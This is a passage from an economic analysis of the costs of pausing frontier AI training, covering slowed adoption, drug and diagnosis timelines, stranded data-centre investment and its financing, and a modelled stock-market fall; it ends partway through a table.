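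One reply is that AI would keep spreading even if its basic abilities froze at their 2027 level. On this view, economic growth would still rise to more than 5% a year as engineers adapted existing models to robots and other uses. Robots would take over at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030, and the remaining problems would be fairly ordinary, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce.

Opponents doubt that robots will get that far by 2030 even without a pause. They also point out that many proposals restrict chips, which robot developers need too, partly to run simulations that generate training data. Robotics would probably slow down less than chatbots, though, because its main shortage is data.

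The evidence from firms gives little support to the 5% figure. Executives expect half a point a year from AI, and that forecast presumably allows for better models. But the comparison with electricity is weaker than it sounds, because the result depends heavily on the year of the freeze. In 1880 engineers had neither a practical transformer nor an alternating-current motor, so after a freeze people could have kept installing lamps near generators but could never have sent cheap power across a country. By 1900 engineers had both, and a freeze would still have let factory owners spend the next 30 years electrifying.

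Kokotajlo seems to think AI is closer to 1900. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still transform the world on the scale of the internet over 20 years. The economic effect may be smaller than that sounds. Computers and the internet helped raise US productivity growth by roughly a percentage point for about a decade from the mid-1990s, after which it fell back. If frozen AI did the same, D would be about 1 for ten years.

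Kokotajlo also expects far faster growth from more capable AI, so in his view a permanent freeze would still give up most of what AI could add.

### Does slow adoption make a pause cheap?

The argument works if firms have a long backlog. Suppose they need ten years to put the 2026 models to full use and can't go any faster. After a two-year pause, they would still have eight years of work left. The pause would reduce output very little, because they wouldn't have got round to the newer models in those two years. The Tennessee schools are roughly in this position.

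If each new model starts its own wave of adoption, slow adoption postpones the cost of a pause without reducing it much. Suppose firms take eight years to profit from any model. A pause that delays the next model by a year also delays the profits from it by a year. The loss comes eight years from now, and at a discount rate of 3%, a loss of $300 billion then is equivalent to about $237 billion today.

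Firms that have reorganised around AI can switch to a better model very quickly. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro in the middle of the Sierra Leone trial, and classes continued with the new model. A company that has built its software around AI can often do the same. So a pause costs more as AI spreads, and would probably cost the most in programming, where firms have adopted AI fastest.

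Some uses also need abilities that no current model has. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the longest software tasks that frontier models can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures, which rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If governments had frozen AI in March 2024, better harnesses would have made those models more useful, but I doubt anyone would have got a 180-fold improvement out of them.

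Acemoglu and another economist, Anton Korinek, disagree about how many such uses there are. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, their projections of AI's economic effect differ 25-fold, mainly because they disagree about whether AI's current limitations will last. If better models would overcome those limitations, a pause is expensive even while most firms are still learning to use existing ones.

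Bayesian Investor defines training dependence as the share of AI's near-term value that requires new frontier training, and models it at 25%, 50% and 80%. A year's delay would cost $3.4 trillion if all of that value required new training, so those shares imply costs of about $850 billion, $1.7 trillion and $2.7 trillion. The surveys and tutoring trials make the lower end of that range plausible for the first year or two, at least outside programming.

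A pause could also slow adoption. AI companies and their investors pay for much of the software and support that customers need, partly because they expect to sell better models later. If a pause cut their share prices, they would have less to spend. Some managers start AI projects hoping that next year's model will fix this year's faults, and they might not start them if no such model were coming. Recent growth in adoption therefore may not continue under a freeze.

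In Guthmann's one-year case, the loss is probably well below AI's full contribution for that year, because so many firms still have so much left to do with the 2026 models. It is harder to argue that the loss over five years would be small, because by then many firms would have worked through the easier uses of those models and would be missing five years of new ones.

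## What one year of delay would cost in medicine and science

Medicine provides the most emotional argument against a pause, because patients may die waiting for a cure. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that AI advocates used this argument in September's debate over slowing frontier AI. A pause would probably delay some medicines. But a new drug spends about ten years in human trials and regulatory review, and so far AI has mainly sped up the work before those stages.

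### From target to approval

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to search molecular data from patients' tissue for a target, usually a protein that helps drive the disease. The AI picked out a protein called TNIK. The company then used AI to generate and refine candidate molecules that would block TNIK safely. Both steps together took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*.

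Human trials come next. Phase I tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests the drug in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must show that its factory can make the drug to a consistent standard.

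The table combines trial and review times for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* with FDA pass rates from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Typical time | Drugs that move on | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4 to 5 years | | Much faster in some cases |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | About 70% | Perhaps a higher pass rate |
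| Phase II | 3.6 years | About 33% | No clear change |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 25% to 30% | Too few results to tell |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | | Some help with paperwork |

Developing a new drug takes about 15 years. Cutting the discovery stage from four and a half years to 18 months would save three years, and even instant discovery would leave about ten and a half years of development.

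Most drugs also fail. Of every 100 that enter trials, about six reach patients. That figure comes from multiplying the three pass rates, and it is close to the 6.7% chance of approval that Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) calculates for drugs entering Phase I. It would rise to about nine if AI made every drug pass Phase I, or to about 19 if AI made every drug pass Phase II instead. AI could therefore do the most good by predicting which drugs will work in patients, though it has produced the fewest results there so far.

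Trials haven't been getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) puts total clinical development at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) attributes this to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them.

AI may help with some of this. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, expects AI to get better at finding suitable patients, choosing hospitals and drafting documents for regulators. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, doubts it will help much with the bigger job of negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients at each. Doctors also need time to see how the disease progresses. Rentosertib's Phase III trial treats each patient for a year, and faster computers can't shorten that.

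### How AI-designed drugs have done

By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I and four of ten had passed Phase II, according to a count by Jayatunga and colleagues cited in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The 87% Phase I rate is well above the industry's usual rate, while the 40% Phase II rate is ordinary. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether blocking the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

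Even the Phase I advantage may have little to do with AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI projects work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The Phase II figure is based on only ten drugs, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. In two Phase III trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. But Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by combining machine learning with physics simulations, and the company's research chief rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

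Rentosertib has a better claim to the label, because AI chose both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but many drugs look good in small, short trials. The Phase III trial began in September 2026 with a planned 320 patients in China, and AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the date for its main results.

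Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy (*AI in Drug Discovery*). *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and colleagues, 2026), a review that Shaywitz co-wrote, calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

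A pause in 2027 would leave all drugs now in trials on schedule. It would mainly delay drugs that researchers would have designed with the next generation of models, and most of those wouldn't reach patients until the late 2030s.

### Diagnosis

Better diagnosis could help patients much sooner, because a hospital can start using new software without ten years of trials. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step.

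The main test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the design. The doctor or AI being tested sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second AI holds the full case file and releases only what they ask for. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the second AI makes up a plausible result. A third AI grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the tests would have cost.

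MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the others' work.

In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right. Physicians got 36% with textbooks and the internet and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

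These are large gaps, but the physicians were generalists working alone, and a real hospital would send many of the difficult cases to specialists. The answers also didn't affect any real patient's treatment, so the study doesn't show how many lives the system would save. Microsoft plans to test it on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, starting with triage in emergency waiting rooms (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

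A pause would sacrifice little of this benefit. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 model alone got 79% of the difficult cases right, with tests costing $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO organising its work, it got 80% right, and tests cost $2,397 per case. So a model from early 2025 already had most of the diagnostic skill, and better software around it cut testing costs by more than two-thirds. Hospitals could keep adopting and improving such systems during a pause.

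### Why mathematics moves faster

AI has sped up mathematics far more than medicine. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

A mathematician needs no patients or laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again many times a day. Shaywitz explains that Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, makes the same point about computer code. AI improves quickly where feedback is fast, cheap and accurate, but drug developers may wait years and spend millions to learn whether one idea was right.

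Some of biology does resemble mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins because researchers had spent decades measuring them, which gave it correct answers to learn from. Most diseases have no comparable set of answers. Databases list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Koller thinks AI is getting good at designing molecules to act on a given target, but that the target is often the wrong one for treating the disease.

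A one-year pause could therefore slow progress in mathematics more than in medicine. Mathematicians would still have the existing models, though, and a year's delay in proving a theorem would cause few deaths.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument that AI could greatly speed up medical progress is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Amodei expected this to cure most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. At that speed, each year of AI-driven research would achieve about as much as ten ordinary years.

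Amodei argued that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. He has a point, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If 1,600 patients are enough to detect a small benefit, 400 are enough to detect one twice as large. His example was the Covid vaccines, which went from design to authorisation in under a year. But the vaccines had two advantages that a drug for Alzheimer's disease would lack. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials quickly recorded enough infections.

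Koller also expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but she thinks the more ambitious forecasters overestimate how well people understand human biology. In her view, researchers will have to measure much more of it before even a clever AI can work out the cures. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that the industry needs more data on cells and populations, as well as regulatory reform.

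The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin only once AI can do the work of an entire research community, which it can't yet do in biology, so the limited results of 2026 don't refute the forecast. The forecast also didn't lead him to reject slowing down, since he signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026.

### Deaths per year of delay

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and a pause delays that by one year, then about *s* times 60 million people would die whom AI would otherwise have saved.

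| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*s*) | Extra deaths from a one-year delay | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60,000 | A tenth of a year's malaria deaths |
| 1% | 600,000 | A year's malaria deaths |
| 10% | 6 million | Three-fifths of a year's cancer deaths |

Some of these people would die after the pause ended. Suppose AI would prevent 0.1% of deaths in its first year, 0.2% in its second and so on up to 1% in its tenth. If a pause delays these gains by a year, 60,000 more people die in each of the ten years, for the same total of 600,000.

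A one-year pause might also delay medicine by less than a year, because trials would continue and researchers would still have the 2026 models. If it delayed medicine by three months, the toll would be a quarter as large.

Some evidence for an *s* of 0.1% comes from a Taiwanese trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. An AI read patients' heart traces and alerted doctors to those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died with the alerts and 4.3% without them, although the true effect could be close to zero. If the same benefit held elsewhere, hospitals would need to use the system on about 8.6 million similar patients a year to prevent 60,000 deaths. But the AI is a small, specialised program that already exists, so a pause on frontier training wouldn't delay it.

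An *s* of 1% is plausible if a few AI-designed drugs for common fatal diseases succeed, or if better diagnosis saves many lives. No trial has shown either. The case for an *s* of 10% currently depends on forecasts like Amodei's. *s* would be higher still if superintelligence ended ageing, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed for people alive today.

Counting deaths also treats a child saved from malaria the same as a 90-year-old who gains six months. Economists can instead value extra years of healthy life. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimated that slowing ageing enough to raise US life expectancy by one year would be worth $38 trillion. Getting that benefit a year late would lose about $1.1 trillion of its value at a discount rate of 3%. The $38 trillion is what people would be willing to pay for better health and longer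 life, so most of it would never appear in GDP. No AI-designed treatment has yet come close to adding a year to life expectancy.

### What a limit would exempt

How much a limit would set back medicine depends heavily on whether it covers specialised models. Insilico's system and AlphaFold are narrow tools that need far less compute than a frontier model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a training run of that size wouldn't need approval.

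Newer biology models are larger. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein-design model, ESM3, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the 10²⁴ at which the treaty's ban starts. A laboratory with more than 16 top-end chips would also have to move them to a monitored facility, and the treaty's restrictions on training research could slow biologists who want better methods. The pause modeled by Bayesian Investor would restrict biologists much less, because its threshold is far higher.

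Governments could write an exemption for biology, but the exempted tools might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, was stricter on biology. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

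An exemption would protect most of the medical benefits supported by evidence, including faster molecule design and programs that read heart traces. It would protect few of the benefits Amodei forecasts, which depend on general models that can plan experiments, interpret the results and run whole research projects.

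## The American data-centre buildout if frontier training stopped

American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, partly to train models that a global limit would forbid. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the most discussed estimate of where this spending is heading, projects that the US will complete data centres drawing 183 gigawatts (GW) of power by 2032, at a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, wrote the paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September.

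The cost estimate starts with a single campus that draws 200 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power. The rest runs roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips, at about $4 million per rack. With networking and storage, the computing equipment comes to $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion.

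At $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total for 2025 to 2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion, partly because it includes early spending on another 118 GW that companies would finish after 2032. He also assumes that the cost per gigawatt rises by 4% a year, as he explained in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a podcast that 许's *史上最大投资潮* transcribes in Chinese. His total averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, compared with about 2.2% for railway building between 1870 and 1890.

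### A scenario or a forecast

The 183 GW comes from a consultancy's records of thousands of planned and actual projects. Van Nieuwerburgh counts half the capacity of projects with no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Many of these projects don't have funding yet.

In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein objects that people are quoting this number as if it were a prediction. He explains that a scenario shows what follows from a set of assumptions, while a forecast must estimate what is likely once prices, shortages and politics have had their effect, and how likely the alternatives are. The total has also changed, from $8.2 trillion in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft to $10.3 trillion in September and nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year,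 in the October version. Greenstein finds about half of that 3.2% plausible.

Other evidence also points to a lower number. Completing 183 GW in eight years would mean finishing about 23 GW a year. By early September 2026, builders had delivered only about 5 of the 16 GW of AI capacity announced for the year (The Transcript, 2026, *AI Bottlenecks*). Bernstein and Bloom (2026, *The Data Center Pause We Need*) expect the US to spend perhaps $3 trillion on chips and servers through 2035, and estimate that this equipment makes up 60% of a data centre's cost. That implies about $5 trillion in total, half of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure and over a longer period. But forecasts have been rising quickly. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF now expects 194 GW by 2035, 83% more than it expected six months earlier.

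Greenstein's objection matters for the cost of a limit because the $10.3 trillion includes data centres that might never be built, even without a halt. Counting the full amount could therefore overstate how much money a halt would waste. The cost per gigawatt is more reliable, and more useful for estimating how a halt would affect an existing data centre.

### Chips, buildings and power

AI chips lose value quickly, mainly because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, while buildings, substations and power lines can last for decades. The table assumes that each part of a 200-megawatt campus loses a fixed amount of value each year.

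| Part of the campus | Cost when new | Assumed working life | Value lost in an idle year | Value left after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 5 years | $1.12 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | 30 years | $73 million | $1.9 billion |
| Substation and grid connection | $0.4 billion | 40 years | $10 million | $0.4 billion |

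If the whole campus trains frontier models and the owner finds no other use for it, a one-year halt costs the owner about $1.2 billion. Chips account for 93% of that cost, and the building is almost as good after the halt as before it.

A permanent halt would cost much more, but the most that could be lost on chips is small. If the halt came when the campus was four years old, the chips would have only one year of life left. The building and grid connection would account for two-thirds of the remaining value, and the owner would need to find a use for them that lasts decades.

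A halt might also keep existing chips competitive for longer, because manufacturers would have less reason to develop better ones if companies bought fewer new chips. Data centres might stay useful for longer too. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that rising power densities could make today's buildings expensive to upgrade, which would be less of a problem if chips improved more slowly.

The $0.4 billion doesn't cover the power stations. A 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 average households, so 183 GW would use as much as 155 million households, more than the US has. If a utility builds a gas plant for a data centre that never opens, its other customers would probably have to pay for it, according to London Economics International (2025), a consultancy working for an environmental law group.

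In the 1970s, long before AI data centres, a group of public utilities in Washington state started building nuclear plants to meet growth in demand that never came. In 1983 the group said it couldn't pay $2.25 billion of bonds, and the bonds lost nearly 90% of their value, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Utilities can protect their other customers by asking data centres for deposits or "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a data centre pays for its share of the power even if it doesn't use it.

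An early halt would probably strand few power stations. Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that higher demand from data centres would change the grid's capacity very little before 2030 and more during the 2030s. A gas plant connected to the grid can also supply homes, factories or electric cars. A plant that serves only one data centre would have more trouble finding other customers. Inside Climate News' *The Sky Isn't Falling* cites a count of 46 US data centres that plan to generate their own power on site or nearby.

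### How much value would be stranded

In practice, owners would use many of the idle training chips for inference. The loss from a halt is therefore

S = I × t × u

where S is the stranded value, I is the amount invested, t is the share used for training, and u is the share of value that can't move to inference.

The spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle gives a rough value of I for a halt at the end of 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their combined capital expenditure at more than $400 billion in 2025 and more than $800 billion in 2026. Some of this $1.2 trillion went on other things or to other countries, but the sum leaves out smaller builders. If two-thirds of it went on chips that last five years, about $1.05 trillion of value would remain at the end of 2026.

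There are several ways to measure t. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. But frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If the other frontier developers divide theirs as OpenAI does, frontier research and training take just under a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, so training took 60% of the combined spending, a higher share than at OpenAI.

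A limit that banned only final training runs, which produce the finished model, would affect far fewer chips. Most research compute goes on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about 10% of research compute at OpenAI and 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax. Under this limit, t would be between 2% and 6%, but developers would have less reason to run experiments if they could never train the final model.

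The value of u is the hardest to estimate, because no halt has ever put so many chips on the rental market at once. Today's rental prices are a poor guide because they depend partly on bids from the companies that a halt would stop from training.

Demand for inference is the best reason to expect a low u. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If inference grew at that rate and no new chips arrived, it would absorb an idle quarter of the world's chips in less than four months. If it grew by only 50% a year, because customers were no longer getting better models, it would take about eight and a half months. Chips already on order would lengthen both periods.

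Location could make u higher. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that companies can train models far from any city, wherever power is cheap, while inference often needs to run near its users to respond quickly. Distance matters for a chatbot that talks aloud, but much less for an agent that spends an hour writing software, since a signal can cross the US and back in under a tenth of a second. The owner of a remote campus should therefore still be able to sell inference, though perhaps at a lower price.

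Two cases show the range. In the low case, the chips stand idle for four months of their roughly four remaining years, then rent for 10% less. Buildings and power lose about a tenth of their value. In the high case, the chips stand idle for two years and then rent for a third less, while buildings and power lose half their value.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the end of 2026 (I) | $1.05 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
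| Share used for training (t) | 25% | 60% |
| Share of value that can't move to inference (u) | 15% | 60% |
| Stranded value (S) | About $40 billion | About $380 billion |

The low case looks more realistic, at least for a halt that doesn't restrict inference. The high case assumes that every data centre does as much training as Anthropic did in 2025, which is certainly too much. It also assumes that a shortage of inference chips turns into a two-year glut, which could happen if customers lost interest in AI once it stopped improving.

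A later halt would make the loss larger. If companies had spent the full $10.3 trillion before the halt, the same percentages would give losses of about $390 billion and $3.7 trillion, although many of the chips would have worn out by then. With Greenstein's lower path, both losses would be roughly half as large.

These figures leave out any fall in rents on chips already doing inference, because such a fall would only move income from owners to customers.

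### Who would hold the loss

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A halt would immediately end their need for training chips, but they would still owe rent under any contract without an exit clause. They might struggle to pay it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes frontier developers' plans for infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. If a developer defaulted, the cloud company would have to find another customer for the chips.

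The cloud companies have mostly bought chips with their own money and used outside money for buildings and power. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that equity will pay for about 60% of the buildout and debt for 40%, but lenders often supply 70% to 80% of the money for the buildings. A short halt would mostly hurt the investment in chips, so the losses would fall mainly on the shareholders of some very rich companies. A permanent halt would also hurt the lenders, who have lent against assets that need to earn money for decades.

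Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a loss would pass through one of these deals. Meta sold 80% of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and Meta and the funds now own it through a joint venture. The venture borrowed $27 billion against buildings and power systems worth about $30 billion. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 and install its own chips there. It has agreed to five leases of four years each and can leave when any of them ends.

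Suppose Meta leaves in 2033 because a permanent halt has made the campus useless to it, and the venture puts it up for sale. If Meta has guaranteed a value of, say, $20 billion and the best offer is $12 billion, Meta must pay the $8 billion difference. Lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay or the guarantee is too low to cover the debt.

Without such a guarantee, a project with this much debt could fail quickly. Hyperion's income is expected to be 1.12 times its debt payments, so a fall of about 11% would leave nothing for the owners, and any further fall would reduce payments to lenders. Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, while others bought bonds. Some lenders also sell their loans to vehicles that pool many loans and issue bonds backed by the payments, which is called securitisation. Pooling protects investors if one data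 centre fails, but much less if a treaty affects all of them at once.

Banks are more exposed than this list suggests. By Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, which 许 reports, these structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, of which banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion. Banks also lend to private credit funds. In the high case above, buildings and power would lose about $120 billion, and owners and guarantors would absorb the first losses. The loss probably wouldn't threaten the banking system if it were spread evenly, but people outside the deals can't easily tell whether it would be. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the big cloud companies have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion are not on their balance sheets.

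He doesn't know whether a collapse would look more like 2001, when share prices crashed but banks survived, or 2008. In 2008, many investment vehicles that had paid for long-term mortgages with short-term loans collapsed when lenders refused to renew them. Data-centre projects are less exposed to this because they mostly borrow for as long as they expect to use the building, so lenders can't all demand their money back at once. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, thought in January that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". But the boom they were describing depends on high earnings, and a permanent halt would remove many of those earnings by law.

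A halt announced a few years ahead would be easier on lenders than a sudden one, because companies could let leases expire, keep using the chips they own until they wear out, and stop borrowing for new training campuses.

### Money that companies haven't spent yet

If a halt came at the end of 2026, roughly $9 trillion of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion would still be unspent. That money can't be stranded, because investors could put it into something else.

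A training halt also wouldn't free all of the remaining spending for other uses, since inference would still need more data centres. Suppose a quarter of that spending, about $2.3 trillion, was for training. If those data centres would have earned 10% a year and the next-best investments earn 7%, the loss is 3% of $2.3 trillion, or about $70 billion a year once all the money is invested. Estimates of AI's effect on growth already include much of that income.

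If a halt reduced AI companies' borrowing, other borrowers, such as housebuilders, might get cheaper loans. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $700 billion in 2026, and that so much spending on AI may leave less money for other innovations. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, describes the boom as raising growth while putting pressure on capital markets.

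Whether to finish a half-built project depends on the remaining cost and what the finished project would be worth. Suppose a company has spent $3 billion on an $8.2 billion training campus when the halt begins, and the finished campus would be worth $6 billion for inference. The company has lost money, but it should still finish the campus, because the remaining $5.2 billion buys something worth $6 billion. If the finished campus would be worth only $4 billion, the company should stop and look for another use for the land and the grid connection.

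Workers and money also take time to move. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that "we'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, warned in October that halting data-centre construction could cause a recession, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026).

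Both discuss data centres in general, and a training halt would stop only some of them. The US also imports more than 95% of its servers, as Bernstein and Bloom point out, so much of the lost spending would fall on countries that export chips. Buildings and power are about a third of a campus's cost. Even on Van Nieuwerburgh's high path, spending on them is about 1.2% of US GDP a year, and a quarter of that is 0.3%. Losing that suddenly would hurt, especially in towns with a large building site, but would be unlikely to cause a recession alone. A fall in share prices could do more damage. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute adds that fragile financing could worsen any fall in AI spending, though he finds that risk hard to assess.

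### Pausing construction instead

More than two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres in their communities, and local bans on building them have spread from New York to Virginia, Georgia and Texas. Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Bloom, who helped lead President Obama's rescue of the car industry, support a pause in data-centre construction to allow time for negotiation. They want developers to agree to union wages and training, and to pay for local roads, schools and cheaper electricity. Over the longer term, they also want the US to make more of the equipment itself.

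A construction pause would raise the price of compute, whereas a training halt would lower it by freeing chips. Existing chips would stay in use during a pause, but companies couldn't add more, so the owners of existing data centres would gain by charging customers higher rents. Firms that were just starting to use AI might find it too expensive.

A ban on new data centres would also do less to slow frontier models than a limit on training would. OpenAI could keep training on the chips it has, and could move some from inference to training if it thought a better model was worth the loss of customers. If only one county banned data centres, the developer might just build in the next county, or abroad.

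Construction workers would bear more of the cost. Labour makes up just under half of construction costs, and unions have threatened to withhold support from candidates who oppose data centres. Developers would also keep paying interest on unfinished sites, which Bernstein and Bloom estimate at hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a large facility. But a pause would cost little at sites that can't open soon anyway. Some developers now wait up to four years for a large transformer, so a one-year ban on pouring concrete needn't delay them.

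## A two-year pause from 2028 and its effect on firms

In a scenario that the blogger Bayesian Investor modeled in May 2026, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8% if governments paused frontier AI for two years from the start of 2028. The blogger, a private investor who had about a third of their net worth in the chip maker Micron, wanted to know how much a pause might cost. They call some of the model's assumptions "fairly arbitrary".

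### A market that expects 30% growth

During the pause, companies spend 90% less on training, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal speed. Training then resumes under moderate regulation, which holds progress to half its unrestricted speed through 2040, when the model ends.

Bayesian Investor guesses that investors in 2028 will expect GDP growth to climb gradually to 30% a year by 2040 if there is no pause, without claiming that this will happen. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only about 3.5% in the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress. The shareholders in this scenario therefore expect far more from AI than most economists do, and they have more to lose when governments stop it. Bayesian Investor also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble.

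| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Firms selling AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Other firms | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
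| All | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

Other firms recover almost completely within a year. Bayesian Investor expects markets to overreact at first, partly because people who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell when prices fall. Lower interest rates probably help too. In the model, rates in 2029 are about 7% with a pause and 11% without one, with AI companies borrowing enormous sums in the second case. A business that pays its owners $1 a year forever is worth about $9 at an 11% interest rate and $14 at 7%.

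### Which assumptions matter

Bayesian Investor reran the model with different values for six assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
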